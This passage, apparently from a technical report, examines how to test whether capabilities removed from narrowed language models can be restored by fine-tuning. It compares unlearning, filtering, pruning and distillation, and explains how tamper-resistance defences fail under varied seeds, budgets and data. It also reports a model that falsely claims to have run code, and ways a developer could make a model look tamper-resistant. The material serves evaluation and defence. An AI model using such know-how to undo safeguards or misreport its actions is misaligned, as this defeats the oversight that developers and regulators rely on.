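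The 5-to-20 range comes from models with at most 163 million parameters, and it did not hold everywhere. Among models that write chemical formulas as strings of characters, those never taught to close a ring of atoms needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. For English grammar, in models with 300 million parameters, never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many. The removal methods had not reduced the grammar skill to the never-taught level, so each comparison began when the never-taught model had already learned part of it.

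In one of their smaller experiments, chess models that had kept 3% of the training signal for check needed about a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. If chemistry behaved the same way, a reference model whose filter missed 3% of the chemistry would need 5 million tokens instead of 20 million. The retained factor would then appear to be 2.5 instead of 10, an error that would favour the developer. A tester should therefore ask for evidence of how much the filter missed.

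### Predicting the cost from general progress

Marosi and Antal also looked for a way to predict how much training a model needs to acquire a withheld skill. Among models that scored close to the level of a model never taught the skill, the current score was almost useless as a predictor. Given two such models, it correctly predicted which one needed less training 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A measure they call logit distance was correct 85% of the time.

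A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 60% has odds of 1.5 and a logit of 0.41, while 85% has odds of 5.7 and a logit of 1.73. To find the logit distance, the researchers score a same-size model that was taught the skill, at the point when it had made the same general progress as the untaught model. They measure general progress by how well a model predicts everything other than the skill. They then subtract the logit of the taught model's score from the logit of the target score. If the target is 60% and the taught model scores 85%, the distance is 0.41 − 1.73 = −1.32. The negative sign means that the untaught model has already made more general progress than a taught model needs to reach the target.

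For distances *x* below zero, the cost as a share of the cost from scratch is roughly:

cost = 10^(*a* + *b* × *x*)

In chess, *a* was −0.53 and *b* was 1.12. The training needed to relearn the skill is about 30% at a distance of zero and about 1% at −1.32. Each one-logit decrease in distance reduces the training needed by a factor of around ten in chess and web text, and about four in the chemical strings. The relation is based on 312 relearning runs from only 27 original models, and a single line fitted to all three kinds of data typically missed the true amount of training by a factor of about 2.

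The better a general model is at everything else, the less data it needs to pick up a skill it was never taught. Marosi and Antal argue that this explains why Rathi and Radford found that restoring filtered medical knowledge took a smaller share of the pretraining data as models grew. A reference model therefore has to match the narrowed model in general ability as well as in size. A weak reference would learn slowly, and testers would overestimate how much the narrowed model had retained.

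The original general model's 60% in chemistry might also be a better guide than the Python model's 25% to how much training the Python model would need to recover, because it shows how well a model with that general education can do after being taught chemistry. Using it this way would be an extrapolation, as Marosi and Antal did not apply the relation to models narrowed to a single task.

### Results at 7 billion parameters

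The largest models in the preprint had 7 billion parameters, the same as the Python model. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for naming countries' capitals, then restored it at six points during training, in two separately trained models. The figures show how many tokens each needed to reach the target level, as a share of the tokens needed from scratch.

| Point in training | First model | Second model |
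|---|---|---|
| Three earliest points | not reached (at least 36%) | not reached (at least 36%) |
| Fourth | 15% | 22% |
| Fifth | 11% | 12% |
| Last | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The target was a 20% probability on the right capital, well below the 33% and 39% that fully taught models eventually reached. Starting from the last point, a version with the capitals reassigned to the wrong countries took 12 times as many tokens to reach the target as the true version. Starting from scratch, it took only 1.3 times as many, so most of the difference came from a head start on the real capitals.

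The researchers trained another 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers put the Rust documents back, the model closed half the gap after training on 9.4 million tokens of mixed text, or 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

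That 2.1% makes relearning look faster than it was, because the filtered model had already seen some Rust. Counting the 3%, it had read 28% as much Rust by then as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. The filtered model also took much longer to recover working code than vocabulary. At the start, 18% of its answers to Rust programming tasks compiled, meaning that they were valid enough to run, and after 126 million tokens the share was still only 20%. It reached 37% after 500 million tokens, close to the unfiltered model's 41%. A tester who measured only the prediction of terms would have greatly underestimated how much training the model needed to write usable programs.

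These models were each trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Commercial models of this size are trained on trillions. If relearning takes less training as a model's general capability grows, the figures may overstate how much training a commercial model would need, but the experiments did not test this relation at that scale. The capitals result rests on two training runs and the Rust result on one. In all of these experiments, the models lost one skill or a few subjects and otherwise stayed general. None had been narrowed to a single task, and such narrowing might slow a model's learning of everything else.

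### Telling elicitation from teaching

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation, or add a new one, which they call teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that either can improve a model's score from the same starting point. They propose to distinguish the two by how much information the model takes in from the training data.

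As with Voita and Titov's probes, the tester adds up the bits needed to encode each right answer, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. After training, the tester measures how many bits per answer the finished model needs on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is the difference:

EDL = total bits for the *n* training answers − *n* × (bits per new answer for the finished model)

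Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 four-option chemistry questions. Blind guessing takes 2 bits per answer, and both models finish at 0.5 bits. The first model takes 2 bits for each of the first ten answers and 0.5 for each of the rest, a total of 515 bits. Its EDL is therefore 515 − 500 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.5 over the whole set, for a total of about 1,250 bits and an EDL of about 750. Both models started and finished with the same scores, but the second took in about 50 times as much information, so the first probably already had the chemistry knowledge.

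*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of language models, on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. Models needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance when they already had the ability, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to what the model had known beforehand.

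A low EDL can also have other causes. Donoway and colleagues show that a model can learn a lot from one example when the underlying rule is simple, and that a model improves sharply at the start when it only has to learn the answer format. A capable model that never learned chemistry might need little information for either reason, so the tester should also calculate the EDL of the never-taught reference model. Memorisation is less of a concern, because random answers teach a model nothing about new examples and give an EDL near zero.

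Another approach is to limit how much of the model fine-tuning can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper that Donoway also led, found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A set of parameters this small can't store much knowledge of chemistry, so an ability that returns this way was probably there before. The paper presents this as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching, not as a finished test.

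Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into an auditing method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained only a fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour, then compared the result with training all of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, reached 64% of its full-training score for this behaviour with 5% of the parameters. It reached 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever caught it doing. The model learned all three behaviours when Kane and colleagues trained all the parameters and none when they trained too few, so neither setting showed the difference.

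They were looking for habits in models that could already produce the behaviour, which is easier than finding out whether a model knows chemistry. They also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. But Marosi and Antal's chess models give some reason to think the method would work for skills. When Marosi and Antal let only part of the network change, a model could still learn the real rule about check but not the control rule under 36 of the restrictions, both rules under 19, and neither under 9.

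For the Python model, the tester could combine the two ideas by fine-tuning it on real and on scrambled chemistry, updating several different fractions of the parameters. If the model learns real chemistry at a fraction where it can't learn scrambled chemistry, that would be strong evidence of a head start. The tester would still need a reference model that was never taught chemistry to determine whether the head start comes from chemistry the developer failed to remove or from chemistry that any broadly trained model can partly infer.

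## How much fine-tuning should the test allow?

The result of a relearning test can depend on the recovery budget, which is the most fine-tuning that the tester allows when trying to restore an ability. If the Python model needs 2 million tokens of chemistry text to get back to 60%, it fails a test with a budget of 10 million tokens and passes one with a budget of 100,000. A regulator therefore learns very little from a reported pass unless the developer also reports the budget.

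### Units of effort

Researchers most often measure fine-tuning in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are updated once. Batches can be any size, so step counts from different tests are hard to compare. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists several tests of one defence that all ran for 1,000 steps, but the model processed 32,000 texts in one and 64,000 in the others. Counting examples isn't much better, because an example can be a sentence or several pages, and the model may process it once or ten times.

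Tokens are a better measure of how much text someone has to collect. For the computation, a standard approximation is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about 4 more. Training on the same text three times triples the computation but requires no additional text.

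O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on up to 300 million tokens, which gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Pretraining had used 550 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning took 0.055% as much computation. If one GPU (the kind of chip used for training) sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning would take 8.6 hours and cost about $26. A model this size may need several GPUs at once for their memory, but the total GPU-hours would be similar. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller and larger budgets.

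| Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 texts of 512 tokens | 8 billion | 66,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 8 seconds |
| 500 steps, each on 8 texts of 2,048 tokens | 8 billion | 8.2 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes |
| 300 million tokens | 6.9 billion | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 hours |
| Full pretraining | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.8 years |

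Money is the easiest unit for a regulator to understand, but a limit set in dollars goes out of date as chips improve. The $26 also leaves out the wages of whoever collects the data and gets the training to work, which would probably come to far more.

Expressing fine-tuning as a share of pretraining computation shows how it compares with building a new model. EU guidance uses a share of one third to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. But a fixed share allows much more fine-tuning for some models than for others. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.055% would be about 8 billion tokens instead of 300 million. The share is also ambiguous if the developer narrowed the model by distillation, because it could refer to the training of either the small model or the large model it learned from. A tester should therefore report tokens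 and FLOP, which others can use to calculate the other measures.

### What small budgets have undone

Many unlearning methods have failed tests with budgets close to the one in the first row of the table. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the resulting models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. This raised the score on the WMDP biology questions by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model otherwise usable. A single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The models are unlikely to have learned so much biology afresh from so few examples.

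One model scored 70% before unlearning and 26% after. The best of five prompting attacks raised its score only to 28%, while the best attack on its weights or activations raised it to 66%.

Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting across all 65 of their unlearned models, which included versions saved at different stages of unlearning. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompting attack on 64 of them. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, on 60 of the 65. A small amount of fine-tuning is therefore worth including even when the developer will never release the weights, as a stand-in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

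### A defence built to resist fine-tuning

One method in that comparison, TAR (tampering attack resistance), did hold up. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to keep removed knowledge from coming back. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. Then, in each round of training, the software simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on the hazardous material and adjusts the pre-attack weights to make the attack less effective. A second term in the training objective protects the model's other abilities.

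The choice of objective affected how long the resistance lasted. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's errors, the errors rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but soon fell again. They got better results by pushing the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty about the next token, which eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. A tester who stopped after the first few steps could have mistaken the weaker version for a strong defence.

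Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They attacked the TAR model in up to 26 ways, and its score on hazardous biology rose from 28.1% to 35.2% on average. The score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also lowered the score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

An average is the wrong summary for a security claim because an attacker can choose whichever method works best. An average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could mean that one attack restored the full 70.5% and the other 25 averaged 33.8%.

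Qi and colleagues tested an earlier version of the claim, which said the defence could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Using the published model and code, they repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They report that changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. Different training software, slightly different settings or a different prompt format for the final questions could also change the results a great deal.

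Qi and colleagues found the same with representation noising, a defence meant to stop people from training a model to comply with harmful requests. The original tests kept the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the learning rates they tried, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the defence, acknowledges in an appendix that it survived three passes through the attack data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

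Changing the seed can also reverse a comparison between defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared representation noising with a newer method, BECON, by measuring how harmful the models were after an attack. In one setting, representation noising scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, while BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. Lower scores are better, so representation noising did better than BECON with the first seed but worse with the other two.

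A recovery budget should cover repeated runs. If each run has an independent 20% chance of restoring the ability, a tester who tries once will usually report a pass, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs of 300 million tokens would take 86 GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions, or about $260.

### More kinds of data

Besides adding steps, a tester can put in more effort by trying different training data. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a method that resisted one kind of training data better than another. They suspected that ordinary unlearning suppresses all the unwanted facts through a shared mechanism, so retraining on some of the facts would switch off that mechanism and bring back the rest.

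Layered Unlearning is meant to create several mechanisms instead. The developer divides the unwanted facts into groups, say A, B and C, and proceeds in stages:

1. unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C
2. unlearn A and B while keeping C
3. unlearn all three

Retraining on B should then undo the suppression that B shares with the other groups, but not the suppression that applies only to A. In a small classification problem with two groups, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after Layered Unlearning.

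The method also helped in the language model Zephyr-7B-β, but the protection was uneven. With RMU as the underlying unlearning method, someone who had group B could recover group C but not much of group A.

These results came from retraining on multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger had done. Qian and colleagues recovered more when they retrained on ordinary text about the same subjects. For plain RMU, accuracy on the held-out questions was about 5 points higher than after retraining on questions. For the layered version, the gap was about 10 points when they retrained on later groups and tested on earlier ones, where layering had helped most, though some of the protection remained.

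Someone who wants to restore chemistry to the Python model would have textbooks as well as exam questions. A tester who used the whole budget on questions might find that the model doesn't relearn chemistry, when the same number of tokens of textbook prose would have restored it. The tester should therefore report, as part of the budget, which kinds of data were used and how much of each.

### Why the whole curve matters

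Two models can finish a test with the same score after behaving very differently along the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, give the example of one model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing and another that fails at step 50. To take account of the difference, they measure each model every 100 steps and combine the results into the tamper resistance integral (TRI). At step *t* they calculate a score:

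TRS(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The TRI is the area under this score over the whole run:

TRI = ∫ TRS(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*

The published TRI values range from 0.145 to 0.358 for 500-step runs, so the area must have been divided by *T*, which makes the TRI an average score over the run. Multiplying the two quantities at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

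A narrowed model is supposed to fail the general tests, so they would be the wrong measure of its capability. The tester could use the model's Python score instead. The table gives invented results for three models over 500 steps, with the TRI calculated using that score.

| Model | Chemistry score at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | Python score | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers late | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, 27%, 60% | 80% throughout | 0.57 |
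| Recovers early | 25%, 58%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 80% throughout | 0.35 |
| Breaks down | 25% throughout | 80%, then 10% from step 100 | 0.13 |

The first two models have the same final chemistry score but different TRI scores. The third ranks last on the TRI, even though its chemistry score is the lowest, because the fine-tuning wrecked the model and a gentler attempt might have restored its chemistry ability. Chemistry scores alone would make it look the safest of the three.

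Dahlgren and Muhamed found something like the third case in a real model. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B had the lowest TRI of the 11 models they tested. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. Its average capability of 0.144 also suggests this. Che and colleagues likewise found that their TAR models struggled with basic fluency, and call the resistance "unremarkable" for that reason.

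The TRI has weaknesses as a measure of how well a model resists recovery. A model with strong general ability gets a high score even if nobody has removed anything from it, and the top-ranked model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, had no special defence. Small differences are also unreliable. Halving the batch size changed one model's TRI by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the best defended version of Llama and an undefended one. A regulator also can't work out from a single number how much training it took to reach a given level of chemistry ability, but can read this from the curve.

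The spacing of the measurements matters too. A tester who measures every 100 steps would miss the first 16, in which Che and colleagues restored most of the missing knowledge. It makes more sense to measure each time the total amount of training doubles. About a dozen doublings cover the range from 66,000 tokens to 300 million.

### How a model can pass by mistake

Fine-tuning can fail to restore an ability because the tester chose a poor learning rate. If the rate is too low, the weights barely move, and if it is too high, the training damages the model before the ability can return. *Representation Noising* reports an attack that succeeded at a higher learning rate than the ones used for its main results, but raising the rate further ruined the model's text.

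Too little data can have the same effect, especially for skills. Marosi and Antal's filtered model would have passed a test of Rust programming with a budget of 126 million tokens, but not one with 500 million.

It is harder to deal with a model that has become difficult to train on anything. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use very small examples to show how this can happen. Take a model with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, whose output for an input *x* is

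output = *a* × *b* × *x*

Here *x* is either 1 or −1, and the ability being restored is returning *x*. Returning *x* requires *ab* = 1, so the error is ½(*ab* − 1)². Training moves each number in proportion to how fast the error changes with it, which is (*ab* − 1)*b* for *a* and (*ab* − 1)*a* for *b*.

Suppose the developer releases the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about *x*. But the rate for *a* is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and gives the model the full ability. If the developer instead releases it with both numbers at 0, the output is again always 0, but both rates are also 0, so training never changes anything. A tester could run a million steps and record perfect resistance, yet anyone who first moved both numbers slightly above zero could train the model normally.

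Real networks can show a milder form of the same effect. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in a very small language model that had gone through unlearning, without changing any of its outputs. In one run, recovery took 280 steps before the rescaling and 25 afterward.

Rescaling a model without changing its outputs can also make a capable model look resistant to relearning. A 6.9-billion-parameter model released by O'Brien and colleagues, trained on unfiltered data, normally took 125 steps to reach 60% on its training questions. Rescaling raised this to 225 steps, more than the 150 needed by a version trained on filtered data. Both figures are medians of three runs with plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms may respond differently. Still, a developer could make recovery look nearly twice as slow without removing any capability, perhaps unintentionally.

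### Checking that the test could have succeeded

The tester can catch some false passes by checking whether the model has learned the training questions. If the Python model still gets 25% on chemistry questions it has been trained on 20 times, it isn't learning, and its score on the held-out questions doesn't show whether its chemistry capability is gone.

A stronger check is to apply the same fine-tuning to a positive control, such as Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays. If the control's hidden ability doesn't come back, the test is too weak to justify passing the narrowed model.

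Some controls are too easy to unlock. Researchers can make a password-locked model, which answers well only if the prompt contains a password, but if the lock is just light refusal training, even weak fine-tuning might remove it. For the Python model, a better control would be several copies of the original general model, with the chemistry hidden by a stronger method in each. Researchers could then report the strongest method that the test could undo.

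Training on an unrelated task helps identify models that resist all training. The tester could train the narrowed model and the original general model on the same list of invented people and birthdays. If the narrowed model needs ten times as many steps to learn the list, its slow progress in relearning chemistry is only weak evidence that it lost that knowledge. Some slowing is natural because the narrowed model may have lost part of its English. The tester should therefore also train both models on an invented Python library. If the narrowed model has serious trouble learning the library, that would suggest a fault in the training or in the weights, and the tester should try other training algorithms and rescaled weights before recording a pass.

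Searching over settings deals with badly chosen learning rates. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made 40 attempts with different settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. That limit makes sense when a damaged model might only appear harmful. In a test for chemistry, a similar limit on lost Python ability could cause a false pass, because an attacker who wants a chemistry model may not care whether it can still program. Forty attempts at 300 million tokens each would take 345 GPU-hours and cost about $1,000.

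It is debatable whether the resources used to search for successful fine-tuning settings should count towards the total needed to restore the ability. The first person to restore it has to do the search, but others can skip it if that person publishes the settings, and can skip the fine-tuning too if that person publishes the restored weights. The tester should report the resources used by the best run and by the whole search separately.

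Developers should not be the only testers. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers found that the best defences withstand several hundred. This may be partly because developers have little incentive to keep looking for an attack that works. Independent teams that don't share their methods in advance are less likely to all miss the same weakness.

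### Which budgets matter?

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computation used for pretraining, "since at that point they could train their own model without safeguards". On this view, a test needs to cover only attackers who lack the resources to train a model from scratch. Testing at very large budgets would be a waste, because no property of the released weights can stop someone who can train their own model.

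The argument is strong when fine-tuning costs nearly as much as pretraining, and weaker when it costs less. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million. A group with $10 million could not repeat it but could pay for fine-tuning that used 10% as much computation, so it would depend on the released weights. Tests at 0.055% of pretraining, or $55,000 in this case, do not measure what that group could do. "Significant fraction" could mean 1% or 50%, and Tamirisa and colleagues' example of a reasonable limit is 500 steps, which is far below either.

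Pretraining may also be the wrong comparison. Someone who wants a chemistry model could download a general one that already knows chemistry, if a good one is available. Restoring the narrowed model would then be pointless even if it took little fine-tuning, and the narrowing would do little to prevent misuse. But the availability of other models doesn't support a developer's claim that this model is narrow, because the claim is only about this model.

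If the developer claims that the narrowed model is as hard to extend as one that was always narrow, a natural fine-tuning budget is the amount the reference models needed. In the earlier invented example, a model trained only on Python needed 500 million tokens to reach 60% in chemistry. A test with 300 million tokens could refute the claim but couldn't confirm it, because the narrowed model might reach 60% at 310 million. Confirming the claim would take a budget of at least 500 million tokens, whatever share of pretraining that is.

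Attacks on a model may also come to require less skilled human work. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of making the attack more expensive. A budget that assumes weeks of skilled work would then overstate the protection, while a budget measured in tokens or FLOP would change less.

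Qi and colleagues suggest limiting the claim instead of trying to cover every possible attacker, and they compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for the Python model might mean that its chemistry score stayed below 30% in 40 runs by each of two independent teams, using up to 500 million tokens of textbooks and exam questions per run. Someone worried about an attacker with more resources could then see that the test had not gone far enough.

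## Does the way a model was narrowed affect what can be restored?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that models with almost identical outputs can need very different amounts of fine-tuning to regain a missing ability. They trained one language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the outputs almost matched. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way.

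All three models were now about equally bad at Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the other two, at every learning rate. The network that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

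Since the outputs matched, the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. So knowing how a developer narrowed a model gives a tester some idea of what to expect from a relearning test. Developers have more reason to compare methods by how well the narrowed model does its permitted task, which can produce a different ranking from one based on relearning.

### Pruning

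Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python files well. Pruning Llama 3.2 1B and retraining it on Python took much less data than either distillation or training from scratch. That is a reason to prune, but the parts that remain after pruning start with the general model's weights, and a smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that unwanted skills can survive in them.

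The smaller experiment is about parity, which means whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each input is a string of bits. The first few bits are switches, and each switch has its own fixed group of positions later in the string. The right answer is the parity of all the groups whose switches are on, taken together. Suppose switch A's group is 101 and switch B's is 100. The answer is even if only A is on, odd if only B is on, and odd if both are on, because the two groups have three ones in total. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

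Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six switches, both singly and in two combinations of three. They then tried to keep the networks' ability on the first combination and remove it on the second. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the network's error on the first combination, deleted the neurons that mattered least, and retrained the network for 1,000 steps.

Even after the heaviest pruning that preserved the first combination, a thousand steps of further training could often restore part of the second. That is too few steps to learn such a combination from nothing, so some of the original circuitry must have survived. How much survived varied with the random seed, and some networks lost the second combination permanently. Testers therefore need to examine the weights the developer releases, because a good result from another network pruned in the same way may not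 apply to them.

Michaud and colleagues prevented the recovery by preparing the network before they pruned it. They trained it on the first combination for 10,000 more steps with an added penalty:

loss = error on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

The Σ adds up the penalty over all neurons, and λ was 0.001. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron doesn't fade as its weights shrink, so training can push an unneeded neuron's weights to zero. After training with this penalty, they could prune more neurons than before, and they could not recover the second combination at any level of pruning.

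Michaud and colleagues did not rely on this penalty for their main comparison of language models. They used plain pruning followed by retraining because it seemed more efficient, although plain pruning had left an unwanted skill recoverable in the parity networks. They also found that, after retraining, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If the choice of parts hardly matters, there is little reason to think that pruning removed chemistry in particular. They did not test the language models outside Python, so their results can't settle whether it did.

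Removing whole layers does more lasting damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted layers from several language models and tried to restore the pruned models by fine-tuning them on answers written by the unpruned originals. In the most favourable setup, they trained all the weights on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and then tested the models on other problems from the same collection.

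| Model | Before pruning | Best score after retraining | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

Right after pruning, the Llama model solved 0.9% of the problems and the Qwen model 2.1%, so retraining did bring back a good deal. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a publicly released model whose developers removed half of Llama's layers and retrained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, its score on the same kind of problem was only 49% of the baseline. They call this result only suggestive, because Minitron differed from their own models in many ways, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

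To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers removed one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Without certain middle layers, the Llama model often got these wrong, so it had lost some arithmetic ability as well as the ability to write out a long solution. In programming tasks, models missing certain layers could not reliably close brackets.

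This would be a poor way to make the Python model, because the developer could end up with a model that still recognises chemistry facts but writes bad code. On multiple-choice tests, which depend more on recalling facts, the pruned Llama model recovered to about 90% of its original level. A tester also can't assume that a loss in one area comes with a loss in another. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned twelve public models and found that the order in which mathematics, programming and question answering declined differed between model families.

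A pruned model may also have a lower maximum score because it is smaller. If the Python model had lost half its layers and recovered to only 50% in chemistry, short of its original 60%, most of its old knowledge might still be there. The fairer target is the score that a network of the reduced size can reach when trained on chemistry from scratch.

### Distillation

Developers do not normally have an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tried a more practical method. They used unlearning to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then trained a randomly initialized student to match its outputs. They tested three unlearning methods this way, in both the language and the arithmetic experiments. The students relearned the suppressed skills much more slowly than the models they were trained to match, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

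Unlearning methods that do badly in a relearning test may therefore still be useful before distillation, because the student is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs. If those outputs reveal no knowledge of Korean, the student cannot learn it from them, and the suppressed knowledge stays in the unlearned model's weights, which the developer need not release.

The procedure's success depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the best unlearned model kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and scored 1.3% on multiplication and division. The model unlearned with RMU, the method that disturbs activations, scored 62% and 6.8% respectively. The RMU model's student resisted relearning less than the other students did, but more than the RMU model itself.

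Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. They call the method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It changes every weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

The network is unchanged when α is 0 and becomes a fresh random network when α and β are both 1. Lee and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. At α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The damaged network then learns to match the unlearned model's outputs, which repairs the abilities the unlearned model still shows.

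Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes longer. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO reduces computation modestly but reduces labelling more, because filtering requires classifying the whole pretraining dataset, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues' models had at most 500 million parameters and that the relearning attacks stopped at 500 steps, so it is uncertain how well the result holds for a 7-billion-parameter model subjected to more relearning.

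Some procedures that are also called "distillation" should offer much less protection. In Minitron, the student was a pruned copy of the original model, so it started with weights trained on all of the original's data. A student that starts from random weights and sees only Python files can't inherit knowledge of chemistry that way.

### Filtering

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. They kept the documents with fewer, which were the majority, and built a classifier to pick out the harmless ones among the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

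They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list had flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared and so discarded only 5% of the data. Neither filter caused a noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

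For the relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the hazardous papers, about 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. This took about 34 GPU-hours, roughly four times the earlier estimate. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations are scrambled on hazardous text. They report that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences applied after pretraining.

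The most telling comparison was fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is the expected result if circuit breaking only hid the knowledge and the filtered models never acquired it.

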